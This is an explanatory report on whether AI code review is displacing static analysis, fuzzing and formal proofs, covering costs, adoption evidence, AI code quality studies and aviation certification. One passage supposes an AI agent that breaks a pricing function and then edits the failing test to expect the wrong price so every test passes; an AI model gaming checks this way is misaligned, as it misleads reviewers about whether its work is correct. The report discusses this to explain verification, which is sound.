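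Developers may ignore a good tool because of how their company uses it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes how Facebook first ran its static analyzer, Infer, overnight and sent each developer a list of problems. Developers fixed almost none of them. When Infer instead commented on new changes during code review, they fixed more than 70% of what it reported, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same. A company about to replace its scanner should therefore check whether showing the scanner's reports during code review would help.

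False alarms may also waste less time than people think. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) argues that even a noisy analyzer is far more efficient than other ways of finding bugs, because a programmer who knows the code can dismiss a bad warning quickly. The paper came out before AI review became a serious alternative, so teams would have to repeat the comparison.

Dropping a tool is probably efficient if the team has tested the replacement on its own code and found that fewer serious flaws remain for the same money and staff time, including time spent reading reports. The team should also keep a fixed rule or test for each important bug it has already had, so that catching the same mistake again doesn't depend on a model whose output can vary between runs. Even meeting both conditions is not enough if somebody relied on a guarantee that the old tool gave.

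Replacement can also save a company money while harming other people. In the example with 100 flaws, suppose each of the 8 extra flaws costs the company $3,000 and its users $10,000. By dropping the $40,000 analyzer, the company saves $16,000 after paying for the flaws, but its users lose $80,000, which doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

Shared tools and scarce skills call for more caution because they are hard to get back. A company can renew a licence in a day, but it needs much longer to rebuild a fuzzing team or a set of harnesses that has decayed for three years. AI may shorten that time.

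### When cheaper tools create more demand

AI also makes the older methods cheaper, which could increase their use even though AI review leaves them fewer bugs to find. For a company choosing among tools, the result depends on which falls faster, the method's cost or its extra benefit. Let o be the share of the method's benefit that AI review already provides, and d the share by which its cost has fallen. Then

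new benefit per dollar = old benefit per dollar × (1 − o) / (1 − d)

Benefit per dollar rises only if d is larger than o. In the example, the LLM finds 80% of what the analyzer finds, so the analyzer's cost has to fall by more than 80%. If AI filtering and automatic rule-writing cut it from $40,000 to $16,000, each extra flaw costs $2,000, twice the original $1,000. If they cut it to $6,000, each extra flaw costs $750, and the analyzer gives more benefit per dollar than it did before AI review.

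A proof can provide a guarantee and AI review can't, so for a buyer who needs one, AI review may supply only a small share of a proof's benefit. If that share is 30% and the cost of the proof falls by 90%, the buyer gets the remaining 70% of the benefit for a tenth of the cost, which is seven times the original benefit per dollar.

If proofs get cheaper, total spending on them could fall even as more projects have them. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 projects buy a proof when it costs $1 million. If the price drops to $50,000 and 100 projects buy one, total spending rises from $2 million to $5 million. If only 20 buy one, spending falls to $1 million, although ten times as many projects have a proof. Spending falls in that case because proofs are cheaper, not because AI review has crowded them out.

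Finding a large number of bugs with AI can create demand for proofs. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* points out that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month with the help of AI, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Because an attacker needs only one bug that defenders missed, Galois, like Anthropic, argues for proofs. Galois works in formal verification and would benefit if others agreed. It calls such a proof "the last patch you need", which can be true only for the bugs that the specification rules out.

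A proof could reduce the overload of bug reports that might otherwise push rigorous methods aside. Suppose a team receives 30 reports a year of memory errors in its file parser, and each takes five hours to handle. A proof that rules out such errors would save the team up to 150 hours a year, minus the time spent updating the proof after each change to the parser.

Demand for rigorous methods is most likely to grow where one component serves many users, a failure is expensive for whoever decides what to buy, and people can state clearly what the code must do. Encryption libraries and operating-system kernels fit this description, but an online shop's discount rules usually don't. The owner may never have written them down, few customers would pay for a proof, and an AI reviewer that finds most of the mistakes may be all the owner wants.

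## What the evidence shows about displacement so far

No known study has tracked whether organisations that adopted AI review then cut, kept or expanded static analysis, fuzzing and proofs, and compared them with similar organisations that hadn't adopted it. Such a study would provide the best evidence. There is also no known documented case of a company dropping a fuzzer or a sound analyzer because of AI. The indirect evidence shows that AI review has spread very quickly and that interest in AI-written proofs has grown at the same time, but it shows much less about what has happened to the older tools.

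### What a good study would measure

Suppose researchers track average yearly spending on fuzzing at two groups of companies:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted AI review | $100,000 | $80,000 | −$20,000 |
| Did not adopt it | $100,000 | $90,000 | −$10,000 |

Spending fell by $20,000 at the companies that adopted AI review, but it also fell by $10,000 at the others, perhaps because computing got cheaper. If the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, AI review accounts only for the difference:

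effect of AI review = (80,000 − 100,000) − (90,000 − 100,000) = −$10,000

A study that looked only at the adopters would blame AI review for twice as much.

Comparing the groups only in 2026 could mislead too, because early adopters may differ from other companies in many ways. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) gives an example from the analytics company GitClear. Developers who used AI daily produced about four times as much code as those who didn't, but their productivity was only about 12% higher than a year earlier. Stronger developers were also more likely to use AI, so AI use probably doesn't explain all of the fourfold gap.

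Spending figures would miss an analyzer that a company pays for but ignores, so researchers would also need to know how many warnings someone dealt with. They would need to adjust for the amount of code too. If AI that writes code doubles a company's codebase while its fuzzing stays the same, each line gets half as much fuzzing without any cut to the budget, and AI review is not the cause.

The closest data to such a study comes from the company Faros AI, which, according to Osmani, tracked 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams as the teams moved from low to high use of AI. Merges with no review rose by 31.3%, and the median review took more than five times as long. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the rest. Osmani thinks reviews were skipped because reviewers couldn't keep up with the volume, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing.

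The Faros figures are moderately good evidence that AI has strained human review, though Faros sells products to companies with that problem. They are almost no evidence about the older tools, because they don't cover analyzers, fuzzers or proofs. Even the trend in human review is uncertain, since Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of AI agents' pull requests merged without human review fell sharply between mid-2025 and early 2026.

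### How quickly AI review has spread

The evidence for adoption is much stronger. GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025) reported that more than a million developers had used its AI reviewer just over a month after the public preview began. By March 2026, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, usage had grown tenfold and Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site. More than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. GitHub sells the product, but it can count its own reviews, so these figures are probably reliable.

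Large companies also use AI review internally. The technology site Winaero reported in 2025 that Microsoft was extending AI to as many as 90% of its pull requests.

Developers may not read a review that runs automatically. In April 2026, GitHub began to separate "active" users, who interact with Copilot's reviews, from "passive" users, whose pull requests Copilot reviews without any response from them. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) gives the example of a company where Copilot covers every repository but only 60% of users engage with it. Developers can also ignore a static analyzer that runs on every build, so a fair comparison would measure engagement the same way for both tools.

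Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews. If that rate held for all 60 million reviews, about 17 million had no comments. A developer might skip another check after such a review, but GitHub doesn't publish what developers did next. GitHub also says the payments company WEX made Copilot review the default in every repository, but doesn't mention whether WEX changed its other tools.

Some of this growth has probably displaced nothing. According to Osmani, Anthropic's AI reviewer raised the share of the company's own pull requests that got a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Most of the additional reviews must therefore have gone to changes that people had barely looked at before. Anthropic sells the reviewer and chose the figure, but the same could plausibly happen at any company where reviewers are short of time.

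AI reviewers may also compete with older tools for money, because companies have a reason to buy more than one AI reviewer. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four of them on the same 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places, and in 93.4% of those places the other three tools flagged nothing. A manager who sees this may buy a second AI reviewer instead of paying for fuzz harnesses. But the test didn't include a static analyzer or a fuzzer, so it can't show which purchase would have found more bugs. Osmani recommends two AI reviewers for payment code, in addition to types, tests, a human reviewer and a separate security check.

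### A rising share that fits several explanations

*The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (Tianzhou, 2026) estimates from public records that AI tools made over 60% of the reviews bots posted on pull requests in early 2026, up from about 20% at the start of 2025. This growth looks like evidence that other bots are in decline.

But the other bots may have posted fewer reviews, the same number or more. Imagine that bots posted 100 reviews at the start of 2025, 20 of them by AI tools. At least three different histories lead to a 60% share:

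| | AI reviews | Other bot reviews | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 2026, if the other bots halved | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2026, if they stayed the same | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 2026, if AI reviews grew tenfold | 200 | 133 | 60% |

In the last row, the other bots post two-thirds more reviews than before. If AI reviews as a whole grew more than sixfold, the other bots grew too. Copilot grew about tenfold, though over a slightly different period, and older AI reviewers may have grown more slowly.

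The records also leave out much of what static analyzers do. An analyzer that stops a build or lists its warnings on a dashboard doesn't post a review, so Tianzhou's figures wouldn't show whether a company had switched it off.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys could fill this gap by asking teams which tools they ran last month and a year earlier, but the available ones mostly ask about concerns and general habits. *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nearly all security leaders in a survey were worried about AI safety and that a third still relied on manual code review before launch.

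The survey provides no evidence about displacement. The word "still" suggests a decline in manual review, but a single survey can't show one without an earlier figure, and a company that relies on manual review may also run a scanner and a fuzzer. The survey is also weak evidence about manual review itself, because it appears to come from Salt Security, a security vendor with an interest in finding that organisations are badly prepared.

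*SoK* (2026) surveyed a narrower group, experienced practitioners who work on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. They said the work of writing specifications kept them from adopting formal verification. They saw AI as a way to speed up the work, which is different from making the result more trustworthy. They came from prominent organisations in a field where mistakes can be very expensive, so most companies probably have even less reason to do this work.

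### Share prices, search trends and vendors

According to CSIS, several technology companies' share prices fell after Anthropic launched Claude Code Security on 20 February 2026. JFrog, which sells tools for managing software components, fell nearly 25% that day. On the next full trading day, CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler fell about 11%, Fortinet and Okta about 6%, SentinelOne about 5% and Palo Alto Networks about 3%.

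CSIS considers six of these eight companies largely unaffected by the product, because they mostly protect running systems or manage who can log in, which a tool that reads source code doesn't do. It considers Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck the most exposed, but its list of share-price falls includes none of them. The share prices therefore give little information about the companies most likely to lose business.

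The timing weakens this evidence further. Investors were already nervous about AI after an earlier Anthropic product for legal work helped cut about $830 billion from the value of software and services shares in six trading days. A share price can also fall before any customers cancel, and it can recover while customers are leaving.

Search trends are also an unreliable measure of how much these tools are used. A team whose analyzer has run on every build for ten years has no reason to search for it. A manager who searches for "static analysis" may be looking for a way to replace it. AI agents can also install and run a scanner without anyone searching for it.

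Smolskas (2026), in *Why do companies still pay for static analysis*, writes that at three recent conferences, people asked why they needed static analysis now that they had LLMs more often than they asked everything else combined. Smolskas works for PVS-Studio, which sells a static analyzer, and so has an interest in showing that companies still pay for one. But his account of the questions is more credible because it is awkward for a vendor to admit. The questions show that many developers doubt the need for static analysis, but not how many have acted on that doubt.

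Revenue would be better evidence than share prices, but only if vendors reported analyzer sales separately. For example, if a vendor earns $50 million from its analyzer one year, then $40 million from the analyzer and $15 million from a new AI product the next, its total revenue rises by 10% while its analyzer sales fall by 20%. Layoffs are also ambiguous, because a vendor may cut staff when AI makes its own programmers more productive.

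At least one vendor at risk of displacement seems to have tried to add AI to its products. The product menu on Checkmarx's *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven’t Materialized, but There’s Still a Threat* (2026) advertises a new line of "hybrid scanning engines" called Fusion, one of which is for SAST. This suggests that Checkmarx still expects customers to buy a scanner, but the evidence is weak because companies often rename products. Customers who replace a conventional scanner with a hybrid one may lose a complete and repeatable list of warnings if the hybrid no longer uses fixed rules to produce it.

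### Shared analyzers and fuzzers

Google develops OSS-Fuzz in a public repository, as GitHub does the CodeQL rules and Meta does Infer, so researchers can check whether these tools are declining. The most useful figures would be the number of fuzz harnesses that still build, how much code they reach, how quickly analyzers get rules for new libraries, and how much each sponsor spends. Without these figures from before and after AI review spread, claims that the tools are thriving or decaying are guesses.

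Counting changes to a tool's code could mislead, because a mature analyzer may need few changes and an AI agent can make hundreds of small ones without improving anything. A fall in the number of human contributors would be more worrying, but even that might mean AI had made maintenance easier.

The shared tools remain useful to people who work with AI. Anthropic and Theorem built their proofs on OSS-Fuzz harnesses, and several AI systems write rules for CodeQL. But this doesn't show that anyone has put more money or time into maintaining the harnesses or CodeQL.

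Skilled people may also move to AI work. Dino Distefano, who co-wrote *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, is among the researchers credited with Anthropic's proof work. One move is not enough to conclude that Infer has suffered. But few people know how to build an analyzer that works on millions of lines of code, so several such moves could harm a shared tool more than a modest budget cut would.

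### Teams that kept, added or dropped a method

A company's own account of what it changed and why is better evidence than a share price, especially when the company doesn't sell the tool in question. Several organisations report that they have kept the older methods. Google runs its fuzzer on V8 alongside an AI agent, and Stenberg's curl project has kept fuzzing and static analysis despite the many AI reports it receives.

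The trading firm Jane Street is the clearest example of a company expanding its use of formal methods. In June 2026, it said it was building a formal-methods team after 25 years of telling people it wasn't interested. It had used such methods in a few special cases, notably in hardware design, but had considered them too expensive even for its most critical software.

Jane Street gives three reasons for the change:

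- **Proofs cost less.** AI models still need guidance with complex proofs, but they can do much of the tedious work, and they help programmers who understand why a program is correct but don't know how to express this in a proof language.
- **Checking takes more of people's time.** AI agents often write overcomplicated code with odd bugs, so people spend a lot of time deciding whether it is fit to release. Proofs could do some of this checking.
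- **Agents work better with feedback.** Jane Street's type system can already reject whole classes of error before a program runs, which helps its agents correct their own code. It hopes that proofs will do the same for more kinds of error.

The last two reasons concern AI that writes code, so this case supports the idea that AI coding increases demand for rigorous methods, but it doesn't show how AI review affects that demand. Jane Street was also only beginning to interview candidates, and its job advertisement, *Formal Methods Engineer*, invites people to "establish a new Formal Methods team". The firm intends to spend money on formal methods but could still find that they aren't worth the cost.

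Jane Street is also keeping its older practices. Antithesis' *Now more than ever* describes a talk in which the firm's Ron Minsky argued that many of them, including type systems, tests and human code review, have become more important now that agents write code. Antithesis sells software testing and has good reason to publicise that view, but Jane Street is a buyer and would bear the cost of keeping useless tools.

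The clearest named case of replacement concerns human review. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who now works alone and releases about 40 pull requests a day. Chen has largely stopped reading the code line by line because of the volume. He writes detailed plans for his agents and built an automated gate, called No Mistakes, that checks their work before it merges. Osmani warns that this approach would be dangerous for a team with many users.

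Public accounts of how companies change their use of these tools are biased towards expansion, because a company that starts a formal-methods team has to advertise for staff, while one that cancels a scanner has little reason to tell anyone. If 100 companies cancelled a scanner and five started such teams, the public record could easily show five expansions and no cuts. The lack of documented cuts is therefore only weak evidence that cuts are rare.

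### Declines with older causes

Even a documented cut in formal verification might have nothing to do with AI review. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes problems that discouraged companies from using proofs long before AI. Some tools rely on a general-purpose solver to prove facts about code, and just renaming a variable can make a proof that used to succeed fail or time out. Engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that this problem worsened as their verified authorization system grew, until it delayed releases. Adding one feature to the seL4 kernel required about a person-year of work on the kernel's proofs.

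If a company drops its proofs after a year of such failures and adopts AI review in the same month, AI review may appear to have caused a decision the company would have made anyway. Donaldson expects AI to help here, because an agent can detect a broken proof and try different settings or extra hints until the proof succeeds again. That could lead a company to keep proofs it would otherwise have dropped.

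Donaldson's career shows one method displacing another before AI review existed. He worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, but became frustrated that they rarely worked on large programs. He then turned mostly to fuzzing because it found real bugs in software with millions of lines of code, and developers quickly confirmed and fixed them. He never gave up formal methods completely, and AI has now led him to start a large new project on proofs. His shift resembles the one people worry AI review will cause, since he moved much of his time from a method that offers guarantees to one that visibly finds bugs.

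### New companies and programmes for AI-written proofs

AI review can't have displaced many formal proofs, because few companies had any. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, October 2025) still described deductive verification, which uses logic to prove facts about code, as outside the mainstream. In December 2025, Kleppmann noted that formal methods were uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft. The main risk for formal verification is therefore that companies that might have adopted it will settle for AI review instead.

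So far, interest has risen. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, wrote in September that formal proofs had become fashionable after half a century as "at best an afterthought" for programmers. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, lists three companies with recent announcements:

- Harmonic has an AI agent that repaired bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results as the original.
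- SF-Tensor is describing a low-level language for NVIDIA's graphics chips in Lean, so that it can prove programs for those chips correct.
- &Truth plans to use Lean to prove that AI-generated software is correct.

These companies show that people are willing to found and fund such businesses, but not that customers use their proofs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) writes that the number of verification startups has soared and guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. He has no count to support this, and he argues that careful checking of what each theorem covers has not kept pace. In *The Agentic Mullet*, Narayan (2026) calls formal verification the future because machines now write code that nobody has read. That piece appeared on the website of Amplify Partners, a venture-capital firm, and investors benefit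 when others share their enthusiasm.

Public funding is somewhat stronger evidence, since a government agency has less to gain from sales. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to use AI to build secure software, hardware and infrastructure with formal assurances. In the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, Ammann (2026) argues that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams once wrote in months, but that the ability to check it has lagged behind. ARIA has since funded teams, including Donaldson's, to build important software components with machine-checked proofs.

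Other official activity shows interest rather than spending. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) comes from an August workshop where experts were to plan how formal methods could set limits on unpredictable AI systems. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the survey examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. The experts' views may guide future spending, but they don't show how many companies use formal methods or have dropped them.

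Audit firms can see demand for formal verification directly. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that formal methods are becoming more common in audits as AI gets better at using them. The firm sells audits and gives no numbers to support this claim. It also admits that it can rarely prove a deployed system secure in an engagement of a few weeks, because clients' code changes often and many clients have no complete specification. That admission deserves more weight than the claim of growing demand because it makes the firm's product sound less impressive.

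Least Authority uses formal methods together with manual and AI-assisted review. Its auditors build a formal model of part of a program and look for cases where an expected property fails. They then trace each failure back to the real code to see whether it is a bug or a mistake in the model. They can also see from the model which parts of the program it leaves out, such as network code and unsafe memory operations, and they examine those by hand. AI seems to have increased the firm's use of formal methods, though mainly as another way to find bugs, so clients get more rigorous testing but usually no guarantee that the code is correct.

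### Money for new proofs and money for old tools

More money for AI-written proofs doesn't necessarily mean more for the tools and people behind them. Donaldson's project, Keystone, is a good example of what the new money pays for. Researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland will build software that runs language models for many users at once, and will use AI to prove that the software behaves correctly. A failure could leak one user's data to another or make the service unavailable. A language model's mathematics provides an unusually clear specification because it defines what the software should compute at each step.

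Keystone pays established researchers to work with proof assistants, so the division isn't clean. But a grant to build one verified system doesn't by itself pay anyone to maintain the proof assistant, improve a solver or support a tool that many other projects use. Donaldson says universities undervalue building such tools. In *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, Galois complains that verified systems remain mostly isolated from one another and that verification still operates "like a guild craft". It wants investment in shared infrastructure to connect them. Galois is a formal-methods firm and could win some of that work, but its complaint still suggests that the new money hasn't yet solved the problem.

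New companies also recruit from the small group of people who build the established tools. &Truth's key people include Clark Barrett, known for the solver cvc5, and Sebastian Ullrich, who co-wrote the paper introducing the current version of Lean. Least Authority uses both tools in its audits. Every user benefits if &Truth pays its staff to improve cvc5 and Lean, but the tools could weaken, even as spending on proofs rises, if the staff's time goes to &Truth's own products. Total spending would look the same in both cases, so a study of displacement would have to track who maintains each tool.

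Deep expertise could decline in a similar way. Donaldson had no experience with Lean, but he found AI very helpful for learning it and soon used AI to complete a sizeable proof. He suspects, though, that people who ask a model for help whenever they get stuck will understand less in the long run. He expects fewer people to become true experts and many more to know enough to do useful work.

A decline in deep expertise would matter little for proofs, because a checker tests them, but more for specifications, which the practitioners in *SoK* already find hard to write. Donaldson's forecast is only a hunch, and no one has measured the change. Hiring figures would also be slow to show a decline, since a company with ten people who can use Lean with AI looks better staffed than one with two people who can use it without AI.

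## What it takes to justify trust in code written by AI

AI now writes much of the code that developers check with review, static analysis, fuzzing and formal verification. It writes about half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Companies need reasons to trust the code they rely on, and some of the reasons they had when people wrote all of it no longer hold.

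### What changes when AI writes the code

A person who writes a function usually knows why it works, and a reviewer can ask them. An AI agent also weighs options as it writes, but Osmani points out that coding tools usually discard this reasoning once the change is finished. He quotes a developer who said that reviewing an agent's work made them "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani suggests that agents attach a log of what they were trying to do and what they ruled out. This would save reviewers time, but the log can be wrong because a model writes it too.

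Producing more code can cancel out an improvement in its quality. If AI-written code had 30% fewer vulnerabilities per line but a team produced three times as many lines, the team would introduce 2.1 times as many vulnerabilities as before.

Passing tests are also weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code can change the tests. Suppose a function should charge $90 for a $100 item with a 10% discount. An agent breaks it so that it charges $110, sees a test fail, and edits the test to expect $110. Every test now passes. Osmani advises people to read changes to tests before they read the code. He also recommends mutation testing, in which a tool puts small errors into the program to see whether any test fails. This exposes tests that check nothing, but it wouldn't expose the edited test, which would still fail whenever an error changed the $110 result.

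If a related model reviews the change, it may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote it. The code, tests and review can therefore be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

### How often AI-written code is faulty

Laboratory tests very often find vulnerabilities in AI-written code, while studies of real projects find AI code about as good as human code, or better. The results differ largely because the studies examined different code.

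Veracode, which sells code-security tools, has tested more than 100 models in four rounds. About 44% of the tasks in its 2026 report produced a vulnerability, almost the same as in its first report. The best model, GPT-5.5, avoided the tested weakness in 68% of tasks, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored only two points higher, according to Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*. Results varied greatly by type of flaw, with models passing 83% of the tasks on SQL injection but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. More than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%, so the average is a poor guide to the strongest ones. Veracode gives no figure for human programmers.

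The security company Endor Labs tests coding agents on changes to real projects. The best combination it tested, the Cursor tool with GPT-5.5, produced working code in 87.2% of tasks but secure code in only 23.5%. Endor Labs explains in a later post that a change must pass hidden security tests, which came with the fix for a real vulnerability, to count as secure. The tasks therefore all involve code in which people had already made a serious mistake, and the original code would presumably fail the same tests. The low score shows that agents often repeat such mistakes, but not that they make more of them than people do.

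The field study *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025. A search for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Within 90 days, projects had reversed 6.1% of the merged changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by the agent Devin.

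*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found, in records from 180 million repositories, that projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. When a human fixed a bug, Claude Code had made the previous commit to that file only a third as often as its share of commits would predict.

These results are encouraging, but they have three weaknesses. People may give agents easier tasks. Projects reverse only the mistakes they notice, and a pattern search can't detect a missing permission check. Some of the "human" code may be AI-written, since many agents leave no trace. Osmani cites less favourable figures from two companies that sell products in this market. CodeRabbit compared 320 AI-assisted pull requests with 150 human ones in December 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-assisted group. Faros AI found that incidents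 per pull request more than tripled as teams adopted AI.

Public vulnerability records give only a minimum count of the vulnerabilities in AI-written code. By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 catalogued vulnerabilities to AI-written code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 such vulnerabilities in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. The rise could come from more AI code, worse AI code or better detection. The count also misses many likely cases. The agent program OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but the researchers could confirm AI's role in only about 20, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*.

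None of these studies gives current models and people the same ordinary tasks and then checks both sets of code equally thoroughly for flaws. Until one does, a company can't treat the fact that a person or an AI wrote its code as evidence that the code is safe.

### Agents copy the flaws around them

The code already in a project strongly affects how safe an agent's new code is. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a security-critical piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. They made two versions of each of 20 tasks, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. In one task, a smart card driver either checks the length of some data before copying it or doesn't, depending on the version, and the agent has to write a similar function for another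 card.

When the similar code was secure, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts compiled and avoided the known flaw, compared with only 42% when it was insecure. The average drop across five agents, including the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35 percentage points. Warning the agents about copying bugs, or reminding them of security in general, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points.

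The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the flaw. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review the vulnerable code each had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. They rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

A second review by the same model is therefore worthwhile, although it would leave about a quarter to a third of these flaws in place. Sun and colleagues asked for reviews only of code they knew to be vulnerable, so they didn't measure how many false alarms such reviews would raise.

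The experiment gives companies another reason to keep their analyzers and fuzzers. When these tools help remove an old flaw, they also keep agents from imitating it in new code.

### An assurance case for an AI-written parser

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that evidence supports a claim about a system. It breaks a broad claim, such as "this program is safe to use here", into narrower ones and states the evidence and assumptions behind each. Engineers have long used assurance cases for railways, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. They suit AI-written code because they don't depend on trusting the author.

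Suppose a company runs a website where strangers upload pictures, and an AI agent has written the site's parser, the part of the program that reads the files. The company wants to claim that the site can safely open any picture it receives.

Each file starts with the picture's width and height. To work out how many bytes of memory to reserve, the parser multiplies the width by the height and then by 4, because each pixel takes four bytes. A picture 65,536 pixels wide and 16,385 high needs 4,295,229,440 bytes. That is slightly more than a 32-bit number can hold, so a parser that calculates in 32 bits gets 262,144 instead and reserves far too little memory.

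A *memory-safe language* limits the damage. In C, the parser would keep writing past the end of the reserved memory, and an attacker might take over the server. In Rust, the program stops at the first attempt to write outside that memory. Using Rust therefore justifies the claim that no file can make the parser corrupt memory, provided the parser uses none of Rust's "unsafe" features and the compiler is correct.

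But a stranger could still take the site down by repeatedly uploading that picture. A sound analyzer would flag the multiplication. The team could then do the calculation in 64 bits and reject pictures of more than 100 million pixels. With those changes, the analyzer could show that no calculation or array access in the parser can fail.

The analyzer works on a model of the program, so the team also fuzzes the finished program on a real server, with limits on time and memory. A tiny compressed file that takes ten minutes to open breaks no rule that the analyzer checks, but the fuzzer could catch it. Its evidence is statistical. If n inputs drawn at random all succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n such inputs would fail, since

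(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

If three billion runs on randomly chosen files turn up no slow ones, we can be 95% confident that at most about one file in a billion is slow. But this doesn't show that no slow file exists, and an attacker can search for one rather than choose files at random.

A parser can be fast and never crash but still produce the wrong picture. To rule this out, the team needs a proof that the parser decodes every valid file into the pixels the format's standard defines. As with the compression libraries, proving that saving and reopening an image returns the original wouldn't be enough, because that property would hold even if the agent had swapped red and blue in both steps.

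LLM review can look for harmful behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. For example, an image format might let a picture specify a separate file of colour settings, and its parser might open whatever file is specified. An attacker could use this to read private files on the server without causing a crash or a wrong pixel. An LLM reviewer may well notice this, but a clean review can't show that no similar flaws remain. The team can turn this weak evidence into a firm claim by running the parser in a sandbox that blocks access to other files.

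People still have to decide whether all of this is enough, because no tool can derive from the code what customers need. Some customers may upload medical scans of more than 100 million pixels, or prefer part of a damaged picture to an error message.

| If the team removes | It can no longer claim that | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| The memory-safe language | No file can corrupt memory | The oversized picture overwrites other data |
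| The sound analyzer | No file can make a calculation or array access fail | The oversized picture stops the server |
| Fuzzing | The finished program kept within its limits on billions of files | A small file that takes ten minutes to open |
| The proof | Every valid file gives the right pixels | Red and blue swapped in a rare type of file |
| LLM review | Somebody or something looked for dangers that no rule describes | A picture that makes the parser open private files |
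| Human judgement | These claims are the right ones for this website | A limit that rejects customers' medical scans |

Some of the evidence overlaps. If the parser were written in C, a sound analyzer that covers memory errors could support the memory-safety claim in place of the language, though there would be many more alarms to resolve. An LLM review couldn't, because the claim covers every file the parser might read.

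Not every project needs every claim. Someone writing a program for their own holiday pictures could reasonably use only the memory-safe language and a few tests. But a team that writes the claims down can see what it gives up when it drops a method, which it can't see from a list of bugs found.

### What certification requires of a checking tool

In some industries, a company has to convince an outside authority, as well as itself, that its code can be trusted. An article in Embedded Computing Design argues that an AI agent can't supply the evidence that standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices require, because its output is probabilistic. This is true of an AI reviewer working alone, but the standards allow more use of AI than the article suggests.

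For civil aircraft, the standard DO-178C sets stricter objectives the worse a software failure would be, from Level E, where it would have no effect on safety, up to Level A, where it could be catastrophic. A company must *qualify* a tool, which means showing that it is fit for a stated purpose, if the tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The supplement DO-330 explains how to do this, at five levels of rigour. For Level A software, the level depends on what the tool could get wrong:

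| How the company uses the tool | Example | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| It produces part of the aircraft's software and could add an error | A code generator whose output nobody verifies | 1, the strictest |
| It checks the software, and its result also justifies skipping some other activity | An analyzer whose clean result replaces certain tests | 4 |
| It checks the software and replaces only the activity it automates | A program that checks coding rules | 5 |

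Even at level 5, the company must write down what the tool is supposed to detect, test a fixed version of it against those requirements in the setting where engineers will use it, and control any change.

An AI reviewer has trouble at each step. A hosted model can change without notice, which would undo the qualification. Its output also varies between runs. DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools, though US regulators later accepted some variation in a tool's output if it couldn't affect whether the result was correct. An AI reviewer that finds an overflow in one run and misses it in another fails even this looser test.

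The main problem is that nobody can write a suitable requirement for the model to meet, even if it is frozen and all randomness is removed. "Detects every overflow" is false, and although "detects 95% of the overflows in our test set" may be true, the authority still wouldn't know whether the aircraft's own code contains an overflow that the model missed.

The formal-methods supplement, DO-333, lets formal analysis replace some reviews and tests if the company justifies that the method is sound and states its assumptions. Some testing on the real hardware remains necessary. An LLM reviewer can't meet the soundness condition, but a sound analyzer or a proof checker can.

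A company can still use AI in two ways without qualifying it. It may use AI as an extra check and claim no credit for it, or it may let AI do the work and then verify the output by an accepted method. For example, if a model writes a proof and a qualified checker accepts it, the company doesn't have to qualify the model. The same arrangement makes AI safe to use inside a sound analyzer.
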